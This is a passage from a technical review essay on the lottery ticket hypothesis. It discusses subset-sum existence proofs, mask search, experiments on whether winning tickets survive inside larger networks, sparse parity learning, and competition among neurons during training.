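and S grows very quickly with width. This treats overlapping subnetworks as independent, the same mistake that gave such misleading odds in the XOR example. In an infinitely wide network the conclusion still holds, because the network contains as many non-overlapping subnetworks as anyone could need. But that argument alone would require an absurdly wide network.

### Why a modest surplus of random weights is enough

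Proofs that such subnetworks exist avoid this problem by building the target network one weight at a time. Malach and colleagues gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They showed that a random network can contain a good approximation to any target network with bounded weights, if the random network is twice as deep as the target and wider by a polynomial factor. They also showed that deleting whole neurons, instead of single weights, from a large enough two-layer network can approximate any network with the same first-layer weights and bounded second-layer weights. Deleting neurons can therefore replace training the output layer, but it doesn't change what the remaining neurons respond to.

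Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Pruning Randomly Initialized Neural Networks with Iterative Randomization*, give a short version of the argument for one weight. Suppose the target is wx, where w and x are between −1 and 1, and each random neuron computes vσ(ux), where σ is the ReLU function and u and v are random numbers between −1 and 1. The target splits into two parts:

wx = wσ(x) − wσ(−x)

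One neuron with u close to 1 and v close to w supplies the first part, and one with u close to −1 and v close to −w supplies the second. The total error is at most ε if each of these numbers is within ε/2 of its ideal value. A random neuron meets both requirements for a given part with probability at least ε²/16. If ε is 0.1, that is one chance in 1,600, and the formula gives about 11,800 neurons for a 95% chance of reproducing one weight. If ε is 0.01, it gives about 1.2 million.

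It is much cheaper to add several random numbers together than to wait for one that is nearly right. This is the subset-sum idea, which Pensia and colleagues named in the title of their 2020 paper, "Optimal lottery tickets via subset sum". Take six random numbers:

0.83, −0.61, 0.47, −0.29, 0.14, −0.92

If the target is 0.37, the closest single number is 0.47, which is off by 0.10. But 0.83 − 0.61 + 0.14 = 0.36, which is off by only 0.01. Sums of the same six numbers can also match or come close to other targets. For example, 0.83 − 0.61 − 0.92 is exactly −0.70, and 0.83 − 0.29 = 0.54 is within 0.01 of 0.55.

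Six numbers have 64 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. The range of their sums grows much more slowly, so each added number roughly halves the gaps between sums. Ten more numbers make the approximation about a thousand times finer, so the surplus needs to grow only with the logarithm of the required precision. The one-neuron method would need about a million times as many neurons for the same improvement. According to Chijiwa and colleagues, Pensia and colleagues proved that a logarithmic surplus of width is enough and that, for targets with one layer, it is also necessary.

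Extra width and extra time are partly interchangeable in a search for masks, because the random values don't all have to be present at once. Chijiwa and colleagues search for a mask while periodically giving some of the unused weights new random values. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they replaced about a tenth of these every 300 steps. Their idealised theorem lets each weight take up to R random values over time. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the estimated number of neurons needed for one target weight falls from about 11,800 to 120, because any of ten values of u can combine with any of ten values of v. With enough redraws, the network needs to be only twice as wide as the target.

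### Choosing a mask is optimisation

These proofs apply to every target of the right size. The same random network contains a subnetwork that recognises dogs, another that labels dogs as cats, and others that reproduce nonsense. The mask distinguishes the useful subnetwork from the rest, and someone has to find it. A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights takes about 61 million bits to specify, or nearly 8 megabytes, which is ample room to hold the solution.

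For example, by choosing which of the numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 to keep and add together, a mask can make any multiple of 1/16 up to 15/16. Keeping 1/2 and 1/8 gives 5/8, but it would be odd to say that the list already contained the answer 5/8 before anyone asked the question.

A good subset can exist without guiding gradient descent. Suppose a model's output is the sum of all six random numbers above, and training can adjust each of them. The output starts at −0.38, so it has to rise by 0.75 to reach the target of 0.37. All six numbers have the same gradient, so each rises by 0.125 and the model fits the target exactly. But the three numbers that summed to 0.36 before training now sum to 0.735. Training reached the target without using that subset, and the subset's sum is no longer close to the target. Training could favour a good subset in other models, as it favoured one candidate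 in the earlier three-factor example, but proving that such a subset exists doesn't show that training will favour it.

This supports Wentworth's objection that deleting the rest of the network creates the subnetwork's performance. It also means that the demonstrations by Zhou and by Ramanujan are examples of local search. Both train the mask instead of the weights, adjusting one number per weight in small steps by following a gradient.

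In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) argue that the existence of such subnetworks is settled and that the remaining difficulty is finding the mask. They used a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and 5,000 training images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. With 90% of its weights deleted at random, the untrained network had an accuracy of about 9%, no better than guessing. Edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%, depending on what share of the weights it had to keep in each layer. The existence proofs give no practical way to choose those shares.

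Double-scoring gives each layer a set of dummy scores that belong to no weight, one for every real score. The algorithm keeps the top half of the combined list, so the share of real weights it keeps can change during the search. This avoids the difficult choice of setting that share in advance, but it doesn't clearly find better masks of a given size than edge-popup does. With 90% of the weights deleted, double-scoring reached 78.0% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%. On CIFAR-10, with masks of the same size, each method was slightly ahead in one of two comparisons.

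Christopherson and colleagues say that mask search is also sensitive to its initial scores, and that some starting scores may never lead to a good mask. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they attribute a difference of about four points between two of their own edge-popup results to this sensitivity but didn't isolate it in the main experiments. They also warn that mask search can get stuck in local minima, as ordinary training can, but they don't measure how often this happens. Still, their theory doesn't guarantee that gradient steps on the scores will find a good mask, even when one exists.

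Christopherson and colleagues' most useful result for the selection reading comes from training the subnetworks afterwards. They aimed to delete 90% of the weights, restored the initial values of the rest and trained only those. The double-scoring subnetworks began at 82.5% accuracy and finished at 83.4%. Random subnetworks began at about 11% and finished at 83.0%, while the dense network reached 84.5%. Training therefore reduced a gap of more than 70 points to 0.4, even though double-scoring had kept about twice as many weights. These results suggest that, on a task this easy, a subnetwork's performance at initialisation is a poor predictor of its performance after training. A harder task with more data might show a larger difference between the two kinds of subnetwork.

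### Many tickets from one set of initial weights

If the initial weights determine which subnetwork wins, repeated training and pruning from the same weights should find the same winner, or at least keep some weights more often than others. Grosse and Backes tested this in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) by running iterative pruning five times from each of five sets of initial weights per network. Runs from the same weights differed only in other sources of randomness, such as which examples went into each batch. They used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

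The masks were different every time and overlapped about as much as random masks would. On Fashion-MNIST, with 80% of the weights deleted, the overlap in the middle layers scattered around 10%, the value that Grosse and Backes calculated for chance. By the third round of pruning, almost no weight belonged to all five masks, and the number of weights in none of them was also close to what chance would give. In most layers, the sizes of the initial weights were unrelated to those of the weights in the final tickets.

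Some of these subnetworks shouldn't be called winning tickets, because the small convolutional networks had already begun to lose accuracy at the pruning levels where Grosse and Backes compared them. The ResNet comparison is more convincing because that network performed well with only 10% of its weights left, and its masks overlapped no more than the others. But Grosse and Backes trained for only 15 epochs and didn't require each ticket to match a fully trained dense network.

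When Grosse and Backes removed some of the randomness from training, pruning masks from the same initial weights overlapped more than they would by chance, even between networks trained on different datasets. The initial weights therefore affect which weights survive, but in ordinary training the random order of the examples can hide that effect. This agrees with the instability Frankle and colleagues found at initialisation in larger networks. The same starting weights could lead to different regions of low loss, and in such cases they don't determine the winning subnetwork on their own.

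These results provide the many possible tickets that the parallel-search description requires, but they do not show that the tickets compete during training. Each run yields one mask, identified after training, and the other masks come from other runs. Some of the variety may also come from neurons exchanging roles. Grosse and Backes reject this explanation because no two tickets gave identical outputs. That rules out exact copies with their neurons reordered, but the tickets could still have learnt similar features in different neurons, with small differences in their final weights.

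## Tests of whether a winning ticket wins inside a larger network

Pruning experiments test a ticket alone, but the lottery ticket conjecture requires it to win while the rest of the network is still attached. Frankle and Carbin asked whether containing a winning ticket is necessary or sufficient for training to succeed. One way to test sufficiency is to take starting weights that have already trained successfully alone, place them unchanged in a larger network, and train the whole network.

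Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) ran two experiments of this kind, and a third on how quickly failures disappear as width grows. All three come from one preprint, *Lottery Tickets are Misleading!*, which they present as an opinion piece about metaphors. They posted it on Martinelli's website because, they say, arXiv no longer accepts position papers. There appears to be no published reply or independent replication as of early October 2026.

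### Four-neuron tickets in wider networks

In the first experiment, student networks learn to imitate a teacher with two inputs and four ReLU neurons:

f(x) = σ(w₁·x − b) + σ(w₂·x − b) + σ(w₃·x + b) − σ(w₃·x − b)

where w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (−1, −1), w₃ = (1, −1) and b is about 0.87. The training data are 30,000 random points from a square. A student with four neurons can copy this teacher exactly, so success means that the loss reaches zero. In practice the researchers required a loss below 10⁻²⁰ (the appendix gives 10⁻²⁵). To avoid mistaking slow progress for failure, they followed gradient descent with a high-precision solver for up to 15 seconds and then ran a faster optimiser for one more second.

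Seven of 100 random starts succeeded at width 4, and those seven sets of starting weights are the winning tickets. Martinelli and colleagues gave each ticket one, two or three extra neurons with ordinary random weights and trained the enlarged network. They repeated this with 30 random draws of the extra weights, for 210 runs at each width. With one extra neuron, only about 65% of the runs succeeded, so a winning ticket was not enough to guarantee success.

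Each ticket had the same starting weights in all 30 of its runs, so the extra neuron must have caused the failures. That neuron typically starts about as large as each of the ticket's own neurons, and it changes the shared residual from the first step.

According to Martinelli and colleagues, the whole network succeeds only if the ticket reaches the solution and all the other weights end up with no influence. This condition is slightly too strict, because an extra neuron could also share one of the ticket's roles or take it over. The researchers counted a run as a success if the whole network matched the teacher, regardless of which neurons were responsible, so 65% is an upper limit on how often the ticket itself won.

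The ticket may still have helped, because random four-neuron starts succeeded only 7% of the time. The fifth neuron could account for part of the difference, though. The 210 runs contain only seven different tickets, so the 65% average could mean that every ticket fails about a third of the time, or that some tickets nearly always survive and others rarely do.

The task makes interference likely because, with only two inputs, the neurons' directions overlap a great deal. Two of the teacher's four neurons share the direction w₃ and have opposite signs, so together they produce a ramp that levels off at both ends, which neither can produce alone. Random neurons overlap less when there are many inputs, so a ticket might survive more often.

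### Regrowing the deleted weights

The second experiment uses Conv-6, a network with six convolutional layers that Frankle and Carbin had trained on CIFAR-10. Martinelli and colleagues ran 21 rounds of iterative magnitude pruning from each of five random starts. They then reset the tickets from different rounds to their initial weights and switched a random half of the deleted connections back on. The other half stayed at zero.

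They set the regrown weights in two ways. Adversarial regrowth searches for values that turn the ticket's first gradient in the wrong direction. Let g₀ be the gradient of the ticket's weights when the ticket is alone, and g the gradient of the same weights when the regrown ones are attached. The search adjusts the regrown weights to minimise

cos(g, g₀) = (g · g₀) / (length of g × length of g₀)

which is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After 5,000 steps the search stops and ordinary training begins. In the example that the researchers plot, the cosine fell steadily towards −1, so the ticket's weights would have begun by moving almost directly away from where they would have gone alone. The search targets only this first step.

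Adversarial regrowth lowered test accuracy at nearly every level of pruning, which supports the claim that the surrounding network can ruin a ticket. Only the most heavily pruned tickets became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the added capacity outweighed the disruption. This is plausible because, by the appendix's definition, regrowth would make a ticket with 5% of its weights left more than ten times as large. The main text, however, describes the enlarged networks as only slightly larger.

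The second method, a control in the appendix, uses the same positions but gives the regrown weights ordinary random values. This did no harm at any level of pruning. When the researchers grouped the results into two ranges of pruning, the regrown networks were more accurate than the original tickets, presumably because they had more capacity.

The positions are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the values of the regrown weights. The direction of the ticket's gradient may not account for all of the difference, because the adversarial search can also make the regrown weights larger, and the experiment has no control with random weights of matching size.

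The main comparisons also leave out runs whose accuracy stayed at 20% or below, which the researchers treat as training failures. They plot the unfiltered results separately. The filter makes typical accuracy easier to compare, but it removes the complete failures that the lottery explanation is meant to explain.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Adversarial regrowth refutes the claim that a winning ticket succeeds whatever surrounds it, since, as Martinelli and colleagues point out, one counterexample is enough. But the lottery ticket conjecture is about networks with random initial weights, and a random draw would almost never produce values that took 5,000 steps of optimisation to find. Random regrowth is closer to the situation the conjecture describes, and the tickets performed well in that test.

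This doesn't establish that the tickets were independent of the rest of the network. Average accuracy can stay the same even if the added weights help in some runs and hurt in others. The regrown weights may also have contributed to the accuracy, since the experiment measures the accuracy of the whole network and doesn't check whether the ticket's weights reached the same values they would have reached alone. The safest conclusion is that adding ordinary random weights to these tickets typically doesn't make the network worse. Martinelli and colleagues call this robustness to random perturbations and say it doesn't validate the lottery mechanism.

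The control nevertheless fits poorly with part of their own explanation. They argue that tickets exist because pruning selects cases in which the deleted weights were already heading towards zero, and that these weights would have prevented the ticket from succeeding if they had started in a way that did not lead them there. Nobody selected the randomly regrown weights for this property, yet accuracy did not fall. Those weights may have gone to zero by chance, but it seems more likely that many of them became useful or harmless.

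The four-neuron experiment also tests the typical case, since its extra neurons were random, and about a third of its runs failed. The two results may differ because the experiments judge success differently. A student that misses the teacher by one part in a million still counts as a failure, while an image classifier can contain many small errors without mislabelling more pictures. Another possible reason is that the image network has far more spare weights to compensate for a bad one. The preprint has no experiments at intermediate sizes that could distinguish these explanations.

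### Three laws for the failure rate

Even if a ticket does not always win, a wide network could behave roughly like a large collection of tickets. The third experiment tests this by comparing measured failure rates with those that different kinds of lottery would produce. Martinelli and colleagues trained networks from 4,000 random starts at each width from 4 to 7, using a different four-neuron teacher and 1,600 inputs. Here p₀ is the probability of failure at width 4, and m is the width.

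The first law treats every group of four neurons as an independent ticket that fails with probability p₀. The earlier bound for N independent candidates, pᴺ, then becomes

P(failure) ≤ p₀^C(m, 4)

where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four neurons from m. The sign is ≤ because the network might succeed even if no group could do so alone. Counting connections instead of neurons gives far more tickets. Each neuron has two incoming connections and one outgoing one, so a ticket is any 12 of the 3m connections, and a network of width 5 already has 455 of them.

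The second law counts only disjoint subnetworks, which share no neurons:

P(failure) ≤ p₀^(m/4)

Strictly, the number of such groups must be a whole number. Widths 5, 6 and 7 each have room for only one group, so the strict law gives no improvement before width 8. The researchers plot the smooth version because they measured so few widths.

The third law makes each neuron a ticket. Suppose that each neuron independently learns a feature it needs with probability s, and that the network needs four such successes. At width 4 all four neurons have to succeed, so p₀ = 1 − s⁴ and therefore s = (1 − p₀)^(1/4). A wider network fails if no more than three neurons succeed:

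P(failure) ≤ sum over k from 0 to 3 of C(m, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(m − k)

To see how different these laws are, suppose that p₀ is 0.9 (an illustrative value, not the measured rate). Then s is about 0.56, and at width 7 the four terms of the sum are 0.003, 0.028, 0.107 and 0.228, which add up to about 0.37.

| Width | Groups of four | Independent subnetworks | Disjoint subnetworks | Independent neurons |
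|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 35 | 0.025 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

Counting connections instead gives a failure rate of about 10⁻²¹ at width 5. Martinelli and colleagues also consider a small raffle in which each losing ticket drawn leaves fewer losers in the pool. The failure rate then falls linearly with the number of tickets, to 0.5 at width 5 and zero at width 6. They note that this doesn't fit the original idea of a ticket, because initial weights come from a continuous range, so the supply of possible tickets never runs out.

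### What the measured failure rates rule out

The measured failure rate fell with width, but far more slowly than the law for independent subnetworks predicts. It lay between the laws for disjoint subnetworks and independent neurons, and none of the laws matched it. The researchers say it may fall more slowly than an exponential, but they would need to test wider networks to confirm this.

The result refutes the popular argument that a wide network succeeds because it contains a combinatorial number of independent tickets. The law assumes both that one winning group is enough and that the groups are independent, and it is less clear which assumption fails. Martinelli and colleagues attribute the gap to dependence between the groups, and call the interaction between them "the leading term, not a small correction". But their calculation still assumes that one winning group is enough, which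 their first experiment had already undermined.

A more direct test would train each of the 35 groups alone from random starts at width 7, then train the whole network from the same starts. The share of starts with at least one winning group would show how much sharing neurons reduces the effective number of chances. If the whole network failed from a start that contained a winning group, that would show interference during training. Success from a start with no winning group would show that a ticket isn't necessary, consistent with the escape-dimensions account. The preprint doesn't report such a test, though it should be feasible with runs of about 16 seconds.

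The law for independent neurons has a different weakness. It counts any four successes, even if two neurons have learnt the same feature. Suppose instead that each neuron learns one of four features with equal probability and the network needs all four, as in the XOR example. The probability of missing at least one feature is then 0.91 at width 4, 0.77 at width 5, 0.62 at width 6 and 0.49 at width 7. These probabilities start almost exactly where the table does and stay between its last two columns, as the measurements do. Although this calculation is not fitted to the data, it shows that a lottery over neurons, with duplicates allowed, could produce roughly the right kind of decline.

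Width also helped more than disjoint tickets can explain on another small task. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Springer and Kenyon, who trained networks to compute one step of the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Only 3 of 64 runs succeeded with the smallest network that can represent the rule. The success rate passed one half only at three times that width. Three independent copies of the smallest network would have given

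1 − (61/64)³ ≈ 0.13

The 2026 paper offers the lottery explanation for these failures. Its evidence is that retraining from successful networks is sensitive to small random changes in the weights and to flipped signs. However, we would expect the same sensitivity if the good minima of a narrow network have small basins. The extra width might have supplied more tickets or made the basins larger, and we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

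All the evidence about failure rates comes from very small networks. The widest student in Martinelli and colleagues' scaling experiment has seven neurons, less than twice the number the task needs. A law that fits widths 4 to 7 might well fail at width 400. These small networks are still enough to test the combinatorial argument, because its boldest claim is about the first few extra neurons, and the measurements contradict it there.

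### Other definitions of a ticket

Martinelli and colleagues do not rule out a lottery under a different definition of "ticket", but they think its supporters would have to say what scaling law follows and under what conditions. They describe their own alternative laws as a thought exercise and know of nobody who had proposed these readings of the metaphor before.

Some researchers already use smaller tickets. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) analysed single neurons in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron's incoming weights turn towards a direction that is useful for the task, and the neuron grows exponentially faster the closer it gets. Neurons that start near a useful direction therefore grow much larger than the rest. By reducing the loss, they shrink the other neurons' gradients, which slows the growth of neurons that align later. In a two-class task made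 from CIFAR-10, the angle between a neuron's initial weights and its target direction largely predicted how large the neuron would become.

In this account, luck at the start matters, as in a lottery, but the tickets aren't independent, because one neuron's success reduces the others' chances. Martinelli and colleagues object that the analysis assumes that initial weights are vanishingly small and that the set of training examples that switch each neuron on stays fixed. Pinson accepts that this set generally changes during training, but argues that it stays fixed for some neurons over some intervals, which is enough to explain the race.

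The ticket can be even smaller, such as a single frequency inside one neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that the initial weights determine which of a neuron's competing frequencies comes to dominate. Here the frequencies do evolve separately, because of the structure of the task. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) defines a ticket as a set of locations in the network's internal feature space rather than a set of lucky weights. These locations are close to where the finished features will be, and a pruned network can rebuild the computation from them. Dense training makes the useful locations identifiable, so the surrounding network has a larger role than in the original metaphor.

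These tests don't cover two other versions of the parallel picture. In the first, the network averages over many tickets. Liu and Tegmark used this idea in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* to explain why the error fell more slowly than an earlier theory had predicted when they fitted y = x². Their tickets can all be imperfect, so an experiment that counts only an exact copy of the teacher as success has little bearing on them. The second version, from a forum comment in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, involves circuits that share computation and doesn't assume they are independent. But the comment gives no formula for how success should grow with width, so there is no prediction to compare with the measured failure rates.

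## Small tasks with known solutions: neurons as separate attempts

The failure rates that Martinelli and colleagues measured rule out a lottery over arbitrary subnetworks, but not one over single neurons. The best evidence for a lottery over neurons comes from tasks with known solutions, where researchers can check which neurons learned them.

### Sparse parity

In a parity task, each input is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k bits matter from labelled examples. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a light bulb with n switches, where k of the switches always toggle the light and the rest do nothing. The parity is sparse if k is much smaller than n.

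Suppose there are three bits, and the label is the product of the first and third:

| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Of the four inputs whose first bit is +1, two have the label +1 and two have −1. The same holds for the other bits, so no single bit helps predict the label. In larger parity tasks, any group of bits that lacks even one of the k relevant bits doesn't help either.

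There are about 2.1 million possible sets of five relevant bits among 50. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining sets, so a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right one. If the labels have no errors, an algorithm can find it efficiently by solving the examples as exact equations. Gradient descent instead relies on averages over examples, and those averages are almost the same whichever bits are relevant.

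Edelman and colleagues express the difficulty as a limit on success. Suppose a network has r weights, trains for T steps and measures each gradient to within τ, which takes roughly 1/τ² examples. Then for at least one choice of relevant bits,

chance of learning anything about them ≤ 2rT / (τ² × C(n, k))

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Weights, steps and examples multiply one another, so having more of one can make up for having less of another. The proof assumes worst-case errors in every gradient. In all of Edelman and colleagues' main experiments the right-hand side is above 1, so the formula shows which resources can replace one another but doesn't predict when those networks fail.

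### Progress that the loss does not show

When a network learns a parity, its loss typically stays at chance level for a long time and then drops suddenly. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that measurements of the weights showed steady progress towards the solution while the loss was still flat. Blind guessing would make no progress before it hit on the right bits, so SGD does not solve the task that way, even though the loss curve looks as if it does.

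The three-bit example shows where the progress comes from. A ReLU neuron whose incoming weights all equal 1 switches on when at least two bits are +1, which happens for four of the eight inputs. Only those four affect its gradient. For each bit, multiplying the label by the bit's value on these four inputs, adding the results and dividing by eight gives +0.25 for bits 1 and 3 and −0.25 for bit 2. The gradient pushes the weights on the relevant bits one way and the weight on the irrelevant bit the other way, even though no bit alone predicts the label. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. In larger tasks the gap is tiny, but SGD amplifies it step by step.

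This process doesn't require a wide network. If every training example is new, a network whose width depends only on k can find the relevant bits among any number n, using roughly nᵏ examples. Barak and colleagues also found that extra width brought no parallel speedup in this setting and mainly made training times less variable. That counts against parallel search, which should finish sooner with a hundred times as many neurons. One possible reason for the lack of speedup is that, with unlimited examples, even a neuron with a weak signal can average away the noise if it trains long enough.

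### Lucky neurons when data are scarce

A fixed dataset contains accidental correlations that longer training doesn't remove, so a neuron can use its signal only if that signal is stronger than these correlations. Edelman and colleagues argue that in this setting width "plays the role of parallel search", because a wider layer is more likely to contain neurons that start with a strong signal.

In the theory, each neuron starts with s randomly chosen incoming weights set to 1 and the rest set to 0, though training can change all of them. If s is larger than k, the number of relevant bits, a neuron is lucky when its s bits include all the relevant ones. Lucky neurons are rarer when s is smaller, but they are more useful because fewer irrelevant bits interfere with their learning.

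We can calculate the size of this effect for a task with 101 bits, four of them relevant. The signal is the average gradient on a relevant bit's weight, and the number of examples needed to detect it scales as the inverse square of the signal.

| Starting connections per neuron | Share of neurons that are lucky | Signal in a lucky neuron | Relative number of examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 12,400 | 0.0137 | 1 |
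| 33 | 1 in 100 | 0.0023 | 37 |
| 101 | All | 0.0004 | 1,160 |

Edelman and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for even k. Gradient descent learns the parity with at least 99% probability if

width = c₁ × (n/s)ᵏ

number of examples ≥ c₂ × (s/k)ᵏ⁻¹ × n² × log n

where c₁ and c₂ depend only on k, provided s is large enough and training lasts long enough. With four relevant bits, halving s multiplies the required width by 16 and divides the required number of examples by 8. At one extreme, s is proportional to n, and a narrow network succeeds with about nᵏ⁺¹ examples. At the other, s stays fixed as n grows, and about n² log n examples are enough for a network with about nᵏ neurons.

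In the proof, the first gradient step picks out the relevant bits, and the later steps fit only the output weights. The neurons therefore finish searching before any of them has reduced the residual for the others. The parallel description is accurate here only because the proof's training schedule prevents the interference that Martinelli and colleagues observed.

A second theorem covers neurons that start with s connections, where s is less than k. Here a neuron is lucky if all s of its input bits are relevant, and training only has to find the other k − s relevant bits. The required width is about (n/k)ˢ, and the number of examples is about (n/k)ᵏ⁻ˢ⁻¹. The theorem guarantees only that after one step the network contains a subnetwork whose output correlates with the parity. That subnetwork needs about k + 1 lucky neurons with suitable biases. To cover the rest of training, Edelman and colleagues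 would have to show that weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, removes the irrelevant ones without destroying the useful subnetwork.

They then trained about 200,000 networks with ordinary SGD, on tasks with 50 to 300 bits, of which three or four were relevant. The networks had 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons, and most of the datasets had between 100 and 1,000,000 examples. They made 50 runs at each setting and counted a run as a success if the network misclassified at most 10% of new examples within 100,000 steps. For a given dataset size, wider networks succeeded at least as often as narrower ones, apart from differences small enough to be due to chance. At some dataset sizes, the success rate went from 0% to 100% as width increased. The pattern also held for standard initial weights, which the theorems don't cover, but wide networks needed less data when each neuron started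 with two connections.

The results agree with the theory in direction, but the experiments were too coarse to test its exponents. They also showed an effect the theory doesn't predict. At some widths, adding data made success less likely before making it more likely again. Edelman and colleagues don't explain this, though they found that it depended on the amount of weight decay and disappeared in wider networks.

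### Rewinding the five largest neurons

To check whether the successful neurons had been lucky from the start, Edelman and colleagues adapted Frankle and Carbin's procedure:

1. They trained 100 hidden neurons to find five relevant bits among 50, using fresh examples throughout. Each neuron started with two non-zero incoming weights.
2. They kept the five neurons with the largest weights after training and deleted the rest.
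3. They reset those five to their initial weights and trained them alone several times, with different random examples.
4. As a control, they gave the five neurons new random weights before each run.

The rewound neurons started with a high error but improved quickly, while the large majority of the control runs did not. Edelman and colleagues show this in training curves but give no success rate. Because the ticket worked with different examples, its advantage must come from its initial weights. Grosse and Backes had found the opposite in image networks, where the randomness of training largely determined which weights survived.

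The winning neurons were lucky because they could learn the task easily, even though they didn't perform it well at the start. A neuron with only two input bits has exactly zero correlation with a five-bit parity, whichever two bits they are. This fits the simultaneous-improvement reading better than Kokotajlo's summary, in which the winning subnetwork is already decent at initialisation. It also suggests an answer to Wentworth's objection about dog detectors. Gradient descent can strengthen a neuron that doesn't yet detect anything useful, as long as its starting connections give it a clearer gradient than its neighbours.

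The theory only partly explains which neurons won. If a neuron has two random connections among 50 bits, the chance that both are relevant is 10 in 1,225, so a layer of 100 neurons has 0.8 of these on average. The chance of five or more is well below 1%. About 18 neurons would have exactly one relevant connection, so most of the five winners probably started with one or none. The second theorem also requires k to be even, and it gives every neuron tiny weights on all its other bits because the average gradient would be zero without them. In the ticket test those weights were zero, so random variation between batches presumably had to move them away from zero.

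As with Frankle and Carbin's tickets, the five neurons' success on their own doesn't show that the other 95 had no influence on them in the full network. Placing the same five among 95 new random neurons, as Martinelli and colleagues did with their four-neuron tickets, would test this directly.

### Averaging many imperfect solutions

Approximate answers are useful when the task is to square a number, and a wide network can combine many of them, whereas a parity network gains no accuracy from finding only some of the relevant bits. Liu and Tegmark trained networks with one hidden layer to compute y = x², using 1,000 random starts at each width. An existing theory predicted that the error of ReLU networks would fall as 1/N⁴, where N is the width. The error fell at that rate at first as width increased, but then only as 1/N. With SiLU, a smoothed version of ReLU, the error fell as 1/N at every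 width from 10 to 50.

To find out what the tickets might be, Liu and Tegmark trained 1,000 networks with only two SiLU neurons each. The losses clustered around several values, and Liu and Tegmark called the networks in the lowest cluster lottery tickets. In one ticket, the neurons were mirror images, with incoming weights of 0.830 and −0.830, the same bias of −1.168 and the same outgoing weight of 5.686. Such a pair gives the same output for x and −x, just as squaring does. With an output bias of 3.154, this network maps 0, 1 and 2 to about 0.003, 0.997 and 3.992. Liu and Tegmark also found mirrored neurons throughout a network of 10,000 neurons, and concluded that wide networks contain many such tickets and average them in the output layer.

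Suppose there are N tickets, and ticket i outputs the target plus an error eᵢ. The error of their average is (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)/N. Squaring the sum gives N terms of the form eᵢ², each with mean v, and N(N − 1) products of two different errors. If the errors are independent and average zero, so do the products. The result is

mean squared error = (N × v) / N² = v/N

Choosing the single best ticket follows a different law, which depends on how many independent parts the error has. If each ticket's error is one normally distributed number, the best of 100 tickets has about 0.03% of the typical squared error, compared with 1% for the average of all 100. But if the error has 20 independent parts, no ticket is likely to be nearly right in all of them. The best of 100 then has nearly 40% of the typical squared error, while averaging still reduces it to 1%, so averaging can work well even when no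 single ticket does.

The 1/N law depends on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 tickets reduces the squared error only to about 11% of its original value, and more tickets never bring it below 10%. Liu and Tegmark found that their tickets were highly correlated, and they say N should count only the independent ones. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the tickets share, and they saw the loss level off for this reason in some other examples.

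Liu and Tegmark also compared each network's loss with what their formula predicts for averaging two networks of half the width. Networks with two neurons had much lower loss than predicted, and those with four had slightly lower loss, so the parts of narrow networks must work together in ways that averaging can't reproduce. At widths of 20 and 40, the losses matched the prediction. The prediction assumes independent errors, so this match can't test that assumption separately. In a note in their abstract, they call their theory "questionable" but stand by the experimental results.

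The error in these networks also comes from the limits of training. One SiLU neuron could approximate x² as closely as we like if its incoming weight shrank towards zero while its outgoing weight grew without limit. Training doesn't reach such extreme weights, much as it stalls in the flat channels that Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues found. Extra neurons may therefore help by making good approximations easier to reach with moderate weights, which is as much a change in the loss landscape as an increase in the number of lottery tickets.

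### A race between neurons

Tickets' contributions add together in averaging, but in Pinson's account of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tickets compete to contribute. Pinson identifies mutual alignment, unlocking and racing as the three processes that determine which neurons grow large.

Mutual alignment makes neurons more alike. A ReLU neuron learns only from the examples that switch it on. Two neurons that start in similar directions respond to nearly the same examples, so the error turns them towards nearly the same target direction. As they turn, they respond to even more of the same examples, until a whole group of neurons shares one target.

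Unlocking describes how direction controls growth. Let aᵢ be the length of neuron i's incoming weight vector multiplied by the length of its outgoing one, and δᵢ the angle between its incoming weights and their target direction. When a neuron is close to its target,

growth rate of aᵢ = λ × G × cos(δᵢ) × aᵢ

where λ is the learning rate and G is the strength of the error signal that the group shares. A neuron at nearly 90 degrees to its target turns quickly but hardly grows. As the angle closes, the cosine rises and growth speeds up. Before the loss drops, G is nearly constant and growth is exponential. If one neuron stays at 20 degrees and another at 60, the second grows about 40-fold in the time that the first grows 1,000-fold.

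Racing follows from this equation, because G falls for the whole group once the leading neurons reduce the error. Small-initialisation theory describes the same competition, but here the neurons can start growing before they finish turning.

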